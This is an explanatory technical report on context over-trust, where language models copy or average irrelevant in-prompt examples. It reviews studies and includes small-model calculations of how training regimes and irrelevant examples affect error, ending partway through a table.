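# Context over-trust in language models: why models that always follow in-prompt examples fail when the examples are irrelevant

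## What does it mean for a language model to trust its examples too much?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on what training has stored in its weights (the billions of numbers that make up the network) and what the prompt contains. Prompts often include a few solved examples of the task, which usually help. Context over-trust occurs when the prompt's contents determine the answer even though the model would have answered better from its weights alone. It is easiest to see when the examples have nothing to do with the question.

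Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of over-trust in *Training In-Context and In-Weights Mixtures Via Contrastive Context Sampling*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, to translate English into Lithuanian (fine-tuning is further training on one task). During that training, the most similar sentences in the data, with their translations, came before the sentence to translate. The test prompt contained five unrelated English sentences from medical texts, each with a Lithuanian translation, followed by a new sentence saying that the list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials. Instead of translating the new sentence, the model copied word for word the Lithuanian translation of an example saying that each tablet contains 121.3 mg of lactose. A second copy of Qwen, fine-tuned on a different mixture of examples, translated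 the right sentence when given the same prompt, so the prompt was answerable.

In this prompt, the sentence about adverse reactions is the query, the input that the model has to answer. Everything before it is the context. An English sentence together with its Lithuanian version is a labelled example, and the Lithuanian version is its label. The word "label" comes from classification, where labels are short tags such as "positive", but *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses it for outputs of any kind, and this report does the same. The number of labelled examples is k, which is five in this prompt. When k is zero, the model answers zero-shot.

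In-context learning means using the examples in the prompt to answer the query, without changing the model's weights. In-weights learning means answering from what the model learned in training. *Dual Process Learning* (2024), following earlier work, describes it as "query-response relationships encoded in the weights of the network". A good translation may need both. The second copy of Qwen wrote the Lithuanian for "negative reactions" where the reference translation has the Lithuanian for "undesirable reactions". The model had learned enough Lithuanian in training to build the sentence, but it needed a relevant example to supply the preferred term. An example is relevant if its input resembles the query closely enough for its label to help, and the lactose sentence did not.

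### Three ways to use a context

A model can ignore the labels in its context. It can weigh each label by how closely the example's input matches the query. Or it can copy or average the labels whatever their inputs were. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, give a small mathematical model of classification in which all three have a place. One predictor, g, looks only at the query x. Another, h, returns a weighted mean of the k labels in the context (leaving out a small constant that keeps every probability above zero):

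h(x) = w₁y₁ + … + wₖyₖ, with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ) / (exp(−d₁) + … + exp(−dₖ))

Here yᵢ is the label of example i and dᵢ is the distance between that example's input and the query. A gate α, which can take a different value for every prompt, mixes the two predictors:

f(x) = α·g(x) + (1 − α)·h(x)

With α at 1, the model ignores its context. With α at 0 and a sensible measure of distance, it weights each label by how closely that example's input matches the query. If the measure fails to tell inputs apart, all the distances are equal, every weight becomes 1/k, and h simply averages the labels. Three "positive" labels out of five then yield 60% "positive" for any query. Long outputs, such as Lithuanian sentences, can't be averaged this way, so the nearest equivalent is blind copying, in which the model reproduces one example's label whether or not that example's input resembles the query.

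Weighting examples by how well they match the query does not solve the problem by itself, because the weights always add up to one and so only compare the examples with each other. Two examples at distances 0 and 1 from the query get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Two examples at distances 3 and 4 get the same weights, so h still returns a blend of their labels even if neither is useful. This model therefore needs a separate term, α, to determine whether even the best example is close enough. The ideal gate that Chan and colleagues define sets α to 1 whenever g has an expected error no larger than h's on the prompt, and to 0 otherwise. Context over-trust occurs when the gate stays near 0 on prompts where g would have done better. "Trust" is a metaphor for this pattern in the outputs and does not imply that the model has an attitude.

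If every example in the prompt closely resembles the query, matching and averaging give nearly the same answer. Only a prompt with some unhelpful examples can distinguish the two.

### Over-trust as a comparison

Finding out whether examples harmed a model's answer requires a second run without them. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines the utility of a single example as the model's error rate without it minus the error rate with it, so a negative number means harm. The utility of a whole context can be calculated the same way, as the zero-shot error rate minus the error rate with the context in place. The paper's experiments also show that an example's utility can't be judged from the example alone. In a sentiment task with 32 correctly labelled examples, editing the example sentences and updating their labels to match sometimes pushed accuracy below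 the zero-shot level, even though every label was still correct.

Comparing scores with and without examples can change the ranking of models. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested how well open models sort Ukrainian news items by topic. With examples, Llama 3.3 70B scored 55.9% and Mistral 7B scored 54.4%. Without them, Llama scored 58.3% and Mistral scored 6.9%. The examples helped Mistral greatly and may have slightly hurt Llama, although Llama's loss was about five items out of 204 and is not statistically significant. Nine of the ten models that gave usable answers on this task improved with examples.

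Over-trust requires that the examples make the answer worse, but that alone does not establish it. Examples can lower accuracy even when the model doesn't follow their labels. Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of the same length and showed that a longer prompt alone changes the network's internal state. The definition therefore also requires that the context determined the answer. In the Lithuanian case it clearly did, since the output matches a label word for word. We have to infer that the examples made the answer worse, because Malu and colleagues print no zero-shot answer from the copying model for that query. The inference is safe because the output, a sentence about lactose, is about as wrong as a translation of that query can be.

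How much over-trust reduces accuracy depends on how much the model already knows. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used passages of text instead of labelled examples. They asked each question twice, once with a passage supporting the right answer and once with a passage supporting a wrong one. A model that followed every passage would average 50%. A model that knew 60% of the answers unaided would score 60% if it ignored every passage. If it always recognised whether to use the passage or its own knowledge, it would score 80%, the average of 100% and 60%. Following every passage is better than ignoring them all only when the model knows fewer than half the answers unaided. The models tested, including GPT-4o, relied too much on the passages.

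"Context over-trust" is a descriptive label for a failure that several research papers study under different names. Malu and colleagues write about blind copying and about a model that may learn to always trust the context. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) uses "copying bias" for a wrong answer that is also one of the labels in the prompt. In its vowel-counting example, the prompt contains "New York → 2" and "Lyon → 1", and a model makes a copying error if it answers 2 or 1 for "Florida" instead of 3.

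That definition is easy to apply, but it doesn't use a zero-shot comparison, and it includes some errors that are not over-trust. Without the examples, a model could not have known to count vowels. In a task with two labels, both present in the prompt, every mistake counts as a copy. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists other related biases, including majority label bias, a pull towards the most common label in the prompt, and recency bias, a pull towards the most recent one.

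### When following the examples is right

A model should often follow its examples. The clearest case is when labels are defined only in the prompt. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) replaced ordinary labels with "Foo" and "Bar". A model can't know from training which of the two means "positive", so one that answers correctly must have learned the mapping from the examples. A model should also follow its examples when facts have changed since training. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* that stored knowledge can be outdated or wrong.

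Malu and colleagues have user corrections in mind. When a translator fixes a term, the corrected pair joins the pool of examples, and the model should get similar sentences right from then on without retraining. They also require the model to do no worse than one trained in the ordinary zero-shot way on queries that resemble nothing in the pool. A model that blindly copies its examples can appear to meet the first requirement and still fail the second badly.

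Sometimes the instruction alone determines whether a model should rely on its prompt or its own knowledge. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed five models a sentence that contradicted a fact, such as who directed a certain film. When the sentence appeared before the question with no further comment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4% of the time. When told to answer only from the document, models almost always followed it. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. A 99% rate is not a defect in itself, because a model told to answer only from the document should follow it. The 71% rate is a failure because that model was told to use its own knowledge.

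The fault in the Lithuanian case is that the model has no working test of relevance, and a crude test may be little better than none. Malu and colleagues give a second example, in which a small Llama model was asked to translate into Tamil a sentence saying that the Iraq Study Group had presented its report. The model instead returned the translation of an example sentence about a fire during a riot at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison. The two sentences have nothing of substance in common except the word "Iraq", which suggests to the researchers that a shallow cue is enough to trigger the copying. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a similar error in models that reason step by step. When the wording of a worked example overlaps heavily with that of the question, the model often copies intermediate steps and even the final conclusion from the example. The two translation cases were hand-picked as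 illustrations, so they don't show how common the error is.

### Irrelevant examples, false labels and distractors

People often confuse three kinds of unhelpful context, and the Lithuanian prompt can illustrate all of them. The lactose pair is an irrelevant example. It is translated correctly but has nothing to do with adverse reactions. Relevance depends on the query, so the same pair would be an excellent example for a sentence about how much sucrose a tablet contains.

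Another pair in that prompt has a false label. The English side is a fragment about hallucinations, mania and suicidal thoughts, while the Lithuanian side is about losing fat from the legs, arms and face. Someone, or some program, evidently misaligned the source texts. A false label is wrong whatever the query. False labels and irrelevant examples also call for different defences. Checking the labels would not have caught the lactose sentence, and a perfect test of similarity between inputs would still accept a near-copy of the query with the wrong translation. Min and colleagues found that false labels can do surprisingly little harm in classification and multiple-choice tasks, because examples convey the set of possible answers, the kind of input and the format as well as the pairing of input with label.

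A distractor is a passage or statement that does not help with the query. It may have no label, like a page from the tablet's leaflet in English only. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added three kinds of distractor to eleven standard tests: unrelated documents, unrelated chats, and misleading passages written to resemble the question. The misleading passages cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. Label averaging cannot explain this large drop where the context contains no labels.

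Passages, like examples, can be irrelevant or false. Cheng and colleagues distinguish statements that contradict what the model learned in training (the earth is flat, when the question is about the earth's shape) from statements that are irrelevant to the question (the earth orbits the sun). In their tests, models tended not to use their own knowledge in either case. Evidence from distractors is therefore evidence of context over-trust in the broad sense, but only indirect evidence about label copying.

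### The opposite failure

A model could avoid over-trust by never using its examples, and some models come close. When Malu and colleagues fine-tuned models with randomly chosen examples in the prompt, the models failed to benefit even from highly similar examples, and did worse on prompts containing them than models fine-tuned without examples. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports a related loss in chat models, where training on conversations can weaken their use of information from the user. A good score on prompts with irrelevant examples is therefore hard to interpret unless the same model is also tested with relevant ones.

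It is hard to train one network to do both in-context learning, which uses the examples in the prompt, and in-weights learning, which uses what the network stored in its weights during training. In the experiments of *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), most models favored one and could not keep both. The models that did keep both were trained on data in which a few classes were common and a great many were rare.

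## Why can training produce a model that always follows its examples?

Training changes a model's weights to reduce its error on the training queries. During in-context fine-tuning, labelled examples precede each query. If the examples always resemble the query, a model that follows them makes few errors. Training then includes no unhelpful examples, so a tendency to follow those too doesn't increase the model's training error. The model that copied the lactose sentence in the Lithuanian test had roughly this kind of training. It is less clear whether such training must produce over-trust or only allows it.

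### A transformer with three kinds of trust

Malu and colleagues addressed this question in the first version of their paper, from April 2026, by analysing a two-layer transformer small enough to study with algebra. (A transformer is the type of network behind current language models. Its main operation, attention, lets each position in the text take in a weighted mixture of information from other positions.) The revised version, titled *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026), keeps the experiments but has no theory section.

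In the small model, labels are numbers, so the model can average them. Its prediction for a query x\* has three parts:

ŷ = a\*·f̂(x\*) + (a₁y₁ + … + aₖyₖ) + ā·ȳ

Here f̂(x\*) is the in-weights estimate, the answer the model would give from its weights alone. The labels in the context are y₁ to yₖ, and ȳ is their plain average. The shares a\*, a₁ to aₖ and ā add up to one, so giving more to the context leaves less for f̂. The share a\* plays the same role as the gate α in the model of Chan and colleagues.

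Three parameters determine the shares:

- θ₁ responds to the similarity of one example. When it is large, an example that closely resembles the query gets a large share for its own label.
- θ₂ expresses trust regardless of similarity. When it is large, the label average gets a large share in every context.
- θ₃ responds to summed similarity. When it is large, the label average gets a large share if the examples, taken together, resemble the query.

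Only θ₁ can single out an example. The other two parameters can raise or lower the model's reliance on the context as a whole, but they can't direct it to the right label within that context.

### Five ways to fill the context

The analysis compares five training regimes that differ only in how the examples relate to the query. Training pushes the three parameters towards different extremes in each regime.

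| Contexts during training | Parameters in the limit | Resulting behaviour | Context on which it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | All three low, a\* near 1 | Answers from the weights | One that contains a near-copy of the query, whose label the model ignores |
| All examples similar | θ₃ large or θ₂ large, a\* near 0 | Averages the labels | One with no useful example, or with a single useful one |
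| One near example, the rest random | θ₁ large, a\* near 0 | Copies the label of the near example | One with no near example |
| Random contexts mixed with all-similar ones | θ₃ large, θ₂ low | Switches between its weights and the label average | One with a single near example |
| Random contexts mixed with one-near ones | θ₁ large, θ₂ and θ₃ low | Switches between its weights and the near example's label | None of the kinds above, though a near example with a false label would still mislead it |

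When the contexts used in training are random, the labels in the prompt carry no information about the query, so the model learns to ignore them.

In the fourth regime, the model sees both helpful and unhelpful contexts, but relying on summed similarity can still fail when one context mixes relevant and irrelevant examples. Suppose that similarity runs from 0 to 1 and that a context holds five examples. The sum is 4.5 if all five have a similarity of 0.9 to the query, and 0.25 if all five are unrelated, at 0.05 each. With one near-copy at 0.95 and four unrelated examples, the sum is 1.15. A model that relies on θ₃ must then either treat 1.15 as low and ignore the near-copy, or treat it as high and average all five labels, which gives the near-copy's label only a fifth of the weight.

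Adding contexts with one near example removes that weakness, because averaging then produces large errors during training and the model has to learn to identify the example that resembles the query. Mixing in fully random contexts teaches the model that sometimes no example does. The fifth regime includes both kinds of context and is the basis of the training method that Malu and colleagues recommend.

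### Two kinds of trust that fit the same data

Malu and colleagues found two solutions in the all-similar regime, which is why it has two entries for its parameters. With a large θ₃, the model trusts the context only if the examples resemble the query, while with a large θ₂, it trusts any context. The two solutions make the same predictions on the training data.

A made-up calculation shows why. It weighs the in-weights estimate against the label average and ignores the individual labels. The in-weights estimate has a fixed score of 5, and the label average has a score of θ₂ + θ₃ × (summed similarity). The softmax function, which is standard in attention, converts these scores to shares, with each share proportional to the exponential of its score. Every training context has five examples at similarity 0.9, so the summed similarity is always 4.5.

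One model has θ₂ = 9 and θ₃ = 0, and another has θ₂ = 0 and θ₃ = 2. On every training query, both score the label average at 9 and give it 98% of the weight, so their training errors are identical. They differ when the prompt contains five unrelated examples, each at similarity 0.1, for a sum of 0.5. The first model still scores the label average at 9 and gives it 98% of the weight, but the second scores it at 1 and gives it 2%. Training error therefore cannot distinguish a model that over-trusts its context almost completely from one that hardly does.

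So a model can fit the training data whether or not it over-trusts its context. This is a case of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper's examples, from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and other fields, include predictors that did equally well on such data but behaved very differently in use. A held-out test set built like the training set would not reveal over-trust, since its contexts would also contain only similar examples.

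If the data don't determine which of the two solutions the model learns, something else in the training process must. Plain gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves each parameter in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to that parameter. In the made-up calculation, the summed similarity multiplies θ₃, so the slope for θ₃ is 4.5 times the slope for θ₂. If both start at zero and training continues until the label average scores 9, θ₃ ends near 1.9 and θ₂ near 0.4. On the unrelated context, the label average then gets about 3% of the weight, so from this starting point training reaches the harmless solution even though the data don't favor it.

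If θ₂ instead starts at 6, as it might in a model whose earlier training favoured following the prompt, the same procedure leaves the label average with about 81% of the weight on the unrelated context. These figures depend on invented numbers and the choice of optimiser, but they show that two runs on identical data can end with very different degrees of over-trust.

Starting values also mattered in a more thorough analysis of small transformers. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a network must complete a pattern from earlier parts of the text. They proved that the training of such networks can stay within a small set of interpretable coordinates, which makes it possible to follow the competition between circuits (parts of the network that carry out a particular computation). When several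 circuits could solve the same task from the context, the random starting weights determined which one prevailed, with sharp boundaries between the ranges of starting weights that led to each circuit. This makes it more credible that starting weights decide between conditional and unconditional trust, but doesn't show it, because the circuits in that experiment were all different ways of using the context correctly.

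Real fine-tuning data are also less uniform than the all-similar regime assumes. A search for the five most similar sentences returns five sentences even when nothing in the pool is close. Malu and colleagues point out that such data may therefore contain a mixture of similar and random contexts. The poor matches give conditional trust some advantage over unconditional trust. The size of that advantage depends on the number of poor matches, and we can't determine it for any real dataset from the small model.

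### How following the examples starves in-weights learning

A model that trusts its examples only when they are relevant needs another way to answer when they are not. Training that rewards the model for following the context also makes it slower to learn this other way.

The argument needs one derivative. Let f be the true answer and let the training error be the squared difference (ŷ − f)². The in-weights estimate f̂ enters the prediction multiplied by a\*, so a small change in f̂ changes ŷ by a\* times as much. The slope of the error with respect to f̂ is therefore

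2a\*(ŷ − f)

This slope is small when the share a\* is close to zero or the prediction ŷ is close to the truth. When every example resembles the query, training brings about both, because the context labels give a good prediction and the model gives them nearly all of the weight. The error of f̂ appears in the formula only through ŷ, so an in-weights estimate can be badly wrong and still receive almost no correction if the context labels keep ŷ accurate.

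The effect is stronger than the formula first suggests. If the labels in the context happen to average to exactly the true answer, the only remaining error in the prediction comes from f̂. Then ŷ − f equals a\*(f̂ − f), and the slope becomes 2a\*²(f̂ − f), which shrinks with the square of the share a\*. At a\* = 0.5, the slope is half of f̂'s error. At a\* = 0.018, the share left over in the calculation above, the slope is about 770 times smaller for the same error.

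How far training reduces a\* depends on how quickly the two parts of the model learn. If f̂ became accurate early, training would do little to reduce a\* further. But all queries share the three trust parameters, so every training query updates them, whereas learning the right answers in the weights requires learning many different things about many different inputs. Trust in the context can therefore grow quickly while most of the task is still unlearned.

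With random contexts, a\* stays near 1 and f̂ receives the full correction. In the two mixed regimes, f̂ receives the full correction on random contexts and very little on the others. Malu and colleagues describe this as a division of labour in which the weights learn almost entirely from cases where the context is uninformative.

A related effect occurs in ordinary classifiers, whose inputs contain no examples. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network with 500 hidden units that had to separate two groups of points in a plane. In one arrangement, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position of the points. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network achieved a negligible error using the horizontal position alone. Once it classified the points correctly that way, they produced too little gradient for it to learn to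 use the vertical position. In a language model, the labels in a prompt can be the feature that is quicker to learn.

This mechanism creates a second fault alongside misplaced trust. A model may over-trust irrelevant examples, or it may correctly disregard them and then answer badly because its weights were never trained on the task. Repairing the trust parameters would fix only the first fault. In a pretrained language model, the second fault is also a matter of degree, because the model starts fine-tuning with a great deal of knowledge. A starved estimate fails to improve but may still be fairly good.

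### How much the analysis proves

The proofs in the first version of the paper concern stationary points, which are parameter settings where the gradient of the loss is zero. If gradient descent lands exactly on such a point, it stays there. But these proofs don't show that training would reach the point from an ordinary start, or return to it after a small disturbance.

The limits in this model make the problem worse, because slopes can vanish at the extremes even when predictions are poor. Suppose the model with unconditional trust receives random contexts. Its predictions are now poor, but with softmax shares the effect of θ₂ on the prediction is proportional to a\*(1 − a\*), which goes to zero as a\* does. In the limit, a model that is badly wrong on every query would also be at a stationary point. The two solutions of the all-similar regime therefore deserve attention because they fit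 the training data well, and the fact that their slopes vanish adds little to the case for them.

Softmax shares also never reach exactly zero, so the correction to f̂ never fully stops. "In-weights learning stops" should therefore be read as saying that it becomes too slow to matter before training ends, which fits the paper's assumption of a limited training budget. With unlimited training, f̂ could in principle become exact, and a model that ignored its context would then fit all five regimes perfectly.

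One step in the proofs is wrong as it stands. The paper assumes that the true function is Lipschitz, meaning that the answers for two inputs differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs. For inputs of length one with similarity s, the squared distance is 2(1 − s), so the squared difference between their answers is at most 2L²(1 − s). The proof reverses this inequality by using an error of *at least* 2L²(1 − δ₁), where δ₁ marks the similarity of unrelated examples. The Lipschitz assumption limits how fast a function can change but doesn't require it to change at all. A constant function satisfies the assumption for any L, and copying the label of an unrelated example would then produce no error.

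The conclusion holds if we add the missing premise that unrelated inputs usually have clearly different answers. This premise is safe for translation, since two unrelated sentences almost never have the same translation. It is much weaker for two-label classification, where an unrelated example has the right label about half the time. The theory should therefore apply better to tasks with long, varied outputs than to sentiment labels, a difference that the Lipschitz assumption hides.

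The ICML abstract for the paper by Malu and colleagues still mentions the theoretical analysis, but the revised paper drops it and keeps one consequence as a conceptual point: a model trained on random and all-similar contexts could learn to switch between ignoring its context and copying from it. On the tasks where Malu and colleagues compared the two, that mixture did as well as their recommended one when neither included paraphrases of the query. They suggest that real retrieved examples vary enough in similarity to supply the contrast the mixture would otherwise lack. The minimal model is best read as an explanation of how over-trust could arise, and the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

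### What happens when related examples keep recurring

Research on small transformers had already linked in-context learning to related examples in the training context. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) trained networks on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters and a ninth character to classify. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels or look them up in the sequence. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight characters belonged to the same class as the ninth. As the proportion of bursty sequences increased, the networks became better at using new labels from the context and worse at answering from their weights.

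In that experiment, the researchers also had a second class appear three times in each bursty sequence. Otherwise, a network could have succeeded by repeating the most common label, a shortcut closely related to label averaging. A fine-tuning set that always includes similar retrieved examples has no such safeguard.

Having more classes and more variation within each class also favoured in-context learning, and both make memorising harder. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning, even after allowing for how often the network had seen each class. These results agree with the starvation argument, at least over the training times the experiment covered.

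In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with only bursty sequences and trained most networks for up to 50 million steps, compared with 500,000 in the earlier work. In-context learning appeared and then faded, while training error kept falling and accuracy without a relevant example slowly rose. Every training context had contained the answer, so this should not have happened if a useful context simply switched off in-weights learning.

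The gradient formula allows in-context learning to fade, because the slope 2a\*(ŷ − f) vanishes only if the context supplies the answer perfectly or a\* is exactly zero. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention can match the query to an example only imperfectly, so a small error remains and gradually favours solutions that depend less on the context. They also found that wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly, which suggests that circuits compete for space. A penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) seemed to prevent the fading over the period tested, but left the networks with little or no in-weights learning.

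Two years later, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reported a smaller version of the experiment. It used a two-layer transformer, 12,800 classes and two labelled examples per context, one of them always from the query's class. Again the network first learned to look up the label of the matching example. It then switched to a hybrid strategy rather than plain memorising. This strategy, called context-constrained in-weights learning, works only if the correct label is somewhere in the context, but the label doesn't have to be next to the right character.

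They separated the two strategies by swapping the labels of the two examples. A network that follows the pairing in the context gives the swapped label, whereas a network that uses the hybrid gives the label from training. Networks gave the swapped label early in training and the label from training late in training. When the context contained the correct label but no matching character, the hybrid chose correctly between the two available labels about 99% of the time. When the context didn't contain the correct label, accuracy across all 12,800 labels was 0.08%, compared with about 0.008% by chance.

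This result partly supports the starvation argument and partly corrects it. The network hardly developed any ability to answer without help from the context, as the argument predicts when every training context contains a related example. Yet its weights had clearly learned which label belongs to which character. In the minimal model, knowledge in the weights can affect the answer only through f̂, but the real network used that knowledge to choose among the labels in the context.

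The network did show a small amount of in-weights learning. When Singh and colleagues switched off all attention, so that the network had no access to its examples, it still ranked the correct label above a random wrong one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is consistent with a very weak but nonzero correction to f̂.

They also made in-context learning last by using an image identical to the query as the matching example, instead of the same character in someone else's handwriting, as in the standard data. In-context learning then appeared and persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one. An exact match leaves no remaining error for another strategy to remove. This suggests that the riskiest arrangement for fine-tuning is to put a near-copy of the query in every training context, since following the examples is then both easy to learn and hard to improve upon.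 Malu and colleagues similarly found that after training with a paraphrase of the query in every context, accuracy fell sharply on queries without close matches.

### Does in-context learning always fade?

The variety of the training data affects whether in-context learning appears and how long it lasts. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. A network could memorise the chains and use the context to identify which one had produced the sequence, or it could estimate a chain's rules from the sequence, which would also work for new chains.

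Networks trained on few chains memorised them. Above a threshold number of chains, the networks learned the general method but later switched to memorising. The time before this switch rose steeply with the number of chains, so Gibson and colleagues inferred a second threshold, above which networks keep the general method indefinitely. They attribute the first threshold to a race between circuits and the second to the network's limited capacity to store chains.

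Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, obtained the same rise and fall without any competing circuits. They used kernel machines, predictors that combine a fixed set of features and cannot build new ones during training. Each context contained input–output pairs from a hidden linear rule, and the machine had to apply that rule to a new input. The training data used a limited set of rules, 16 in the main illustration. As the amount of data grew, the machines first learned the average of the training rules, then came close to the general solution, which fits a rule to whatever examples the context contains. With still more data, they learned to pull every answer towards the nearest training rule, and their error on new rules rose again.

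On this account, the general solution is a simplified version of the memorising one, and a learner reaches it first. Training can therefore produce a useful behaviour without settling on it. Transformers showed signs of the same process. They began memorising much later when Turnbull and Simon removed the more complex statistical patterns from the set of training rules while keeping the number of rules the same.

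In these two studies, a network that memorises still uses its examples to work out which stored chain or rule applies, so it is not ignoring the context. These studies and the experiments with handwritten characters do not show when the same stages would occur in a language model, because they all trained small learners from scratch on artificial tasks. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has both abilities and usually ends after a comparatively short run. A fine-tuned model may well stop at a stage that longer training would have changed.

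## How does the error change as irrelevant examples are added?

Two models that fit the same training data equally well can still differ sharply on a prompt with five unrelated examples. Going from five to fifty sometimes increases the error, but in label averaging, the simplest kind of over-trust, the error falls as irrelevant examples are added. A little algebra explains why, and also helps make sense of experiments that at first seem to contradict each other.

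### Three calculations

The calculations in this section are original to this report. They treat labels as numbers and measure the squared error of the prediction. The true answer y\* and the labels of all irrelevant examples are independent draws from one pool of values with variance s², the average squared distance of a value from the pool's mean.

Suppose that all k examples are irrelevant and the model averages their labels. In average squared distance, the true answer lies s² from the pool's mean and the average label lies s²/k from it. The two vary independently, so the expected error is the sum:

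s² + s²/k = s²(1 + 1/k)

A model that averages the example labels has an error of 2s² with one example, 1.2s² with five and 1.01s² with a hundred. The error falls because the average of many random labels approaches the pool's mean, which is the best guess without information about the query. A model that copies one of the labels at random has an error of 2s² regardless of the number of examples.

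Now let one of the k labels be exactly right. The average misses the truth by (k − 1)/k times the gap between y\* and the mean of the irrelevant labels. Squaring this, and using the first result with k − 1 in place of k, gives

((k − 1)/k)² × s²(1 + 1/(k − 1)) = s²(k − 1)/k

When the model averages the labels in the prompt, its error is 0 with only the right label, 0.5s² with one irrelevant label added, 0.8s² at k = 5 and 0.99s² at k = 100. Each irrelevant example raises the error, and the first few cause most of the increase. Copying one label at random doubles the average error, because any wrong label the model copies gives an average error of 2s². Translations can't be averaged, so the copying case describes them better. A random copy is wrong with probability (k − 1)/k, or 80% of the time with five examples.

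The share of irrelevant examples matters more here than their number. If r of the k labels are right, the error of the average is s²(k − r)(k − r + 1)/k². With half the labels right, this error falls from 0.5s² at k = 2 to about 0.26s² at k = 100, even though the number of irrelevant examples rises from 1 to 50.

Neither calculation gives the model any knowledge of its own. For that we can use the minimal transformer of Malu and colleagues, which divides its trust between an in-weights estimate, the individual labels and the label average. The in-weights estimate has a fixed score of 1. When no example has any similarity to the query, θ₁ and θ₃ drop out, and each of the k labels and the label average scores e^θ₂. The in-weights share is its score divided by the total:

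a\* = 1 / (1 + (k + 1)e^θ₂)

Irrelevant examples can together outweigh a correct in-weights estimate even when each has little weight. Suppose the estimate is perfect and θ₂ is −2, so that one label scores about a seventh as much as the estimate. The estimate's share, a\*, is 0.79 with one irrelevant example, 0.55 with five, 0.26 with twenty and 0.07 with a hundred. The remaining share goes to the average of the irrelevant labels, so the error with k examples is (1 − a\*)² × s²(1 + 1/k). For these four cases, the error is 0.09s², 0.24s², 0.57s² and 0.88s².

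| Behaviour (errors in units of s²) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages k irrelevant labels | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Copies one irrelevant label | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Averages one right label and k − 1 irrelevant ones | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Copies at random from the same mixture | 0 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.98 |
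| Minimal transformer, all irrelevant, θ₂ = −2 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Minimal transformer, all irrelevant, θ₂ = 2 | 1.75 | 1.37 | 1.15 | 1.04 | 1.01 |

The last two rows differ only in θ₂, but their errors move in opposite directions. When θ₂ is 2, a single irrelevant example displaces the in-weights estimate, and further examples only smooth the average. When θ₂ is −2, it takes seven irrelevant examples to outweigh the estimate, and 403 when θ₂ is −6.

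A low θ₂ only partly protects against irrelevant examples, because unrelated texts usually have a little in common, and these small similarities add up. With θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = −6 and θ₃ = 2, the in-weights estimate gets 5% of the weight when there are five examples at similarity 0.9, as it should, and 98% when there are five unrelated examples at similarity 0.05. A hundred unrelated examples at 0.05 have a summed similarity of 5, which is more than that of the five relevant examples, and the in-weights estimate gets only 2%. A model can therefore pass a test with five irrelevant examples but fail it with a hundred.

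The error grows as irrelevant examples are added if they dilute a relevant one or together outweigh what the model already knows. It doesn't grow if the prompt has no relevant example and the model ignored its own knowledge from the start. A flat error curve can therefore mean either that the model is very robust or that it over-trusts its context completely, and the only way to distinguish them from the curve is that the error is low in the first case and high in the second.

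### Weighting by similarity slows the dilution

Plain averaging is a crude way to use examples. Chan and colleagues (ICLR 2025) worked out how much weighting by similarity can help. Their main result on irrelevant labels, Proposition 1, covers only h, the similarity-weighted in-context predictor in their model, and not the in-weights predictor g or the gate α.

Two details of h matter for the result. It reserves a small probability ε for each of the C classes, and it can favour near examples over far ones only to a limited degree. Inputs have length at most one, and a constant B limits how far the model can stretch distances, so no example lies further than 2√B from the query. The nearest possible example therefore gets at most e^(2√B) times the weight of the furthest, which is about 7.4 times for B = 1.

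Chan and colleagues measure the error by adding up, over all classes, the gaps between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a prediction with all its probability on wrong classes scores 2. If m of the k labels are irrelevant, Proposition 1 puts the error between

2m(1 − εC) / (m + (k − m)e^(2√B)) + 2ε(C − 1)

and

2m(1 − εC) / k + 2ε(C − 1)

Plain averaging would produce the upper limit. The lower limit is the best case, where every relevant example is at the same point as the query and every irrelevant one is as far away as possible. For eight examples and ten classes, with B = 1 and ε = 0.001, the limits are as follows.

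| Irrelevant labels out of 8 | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
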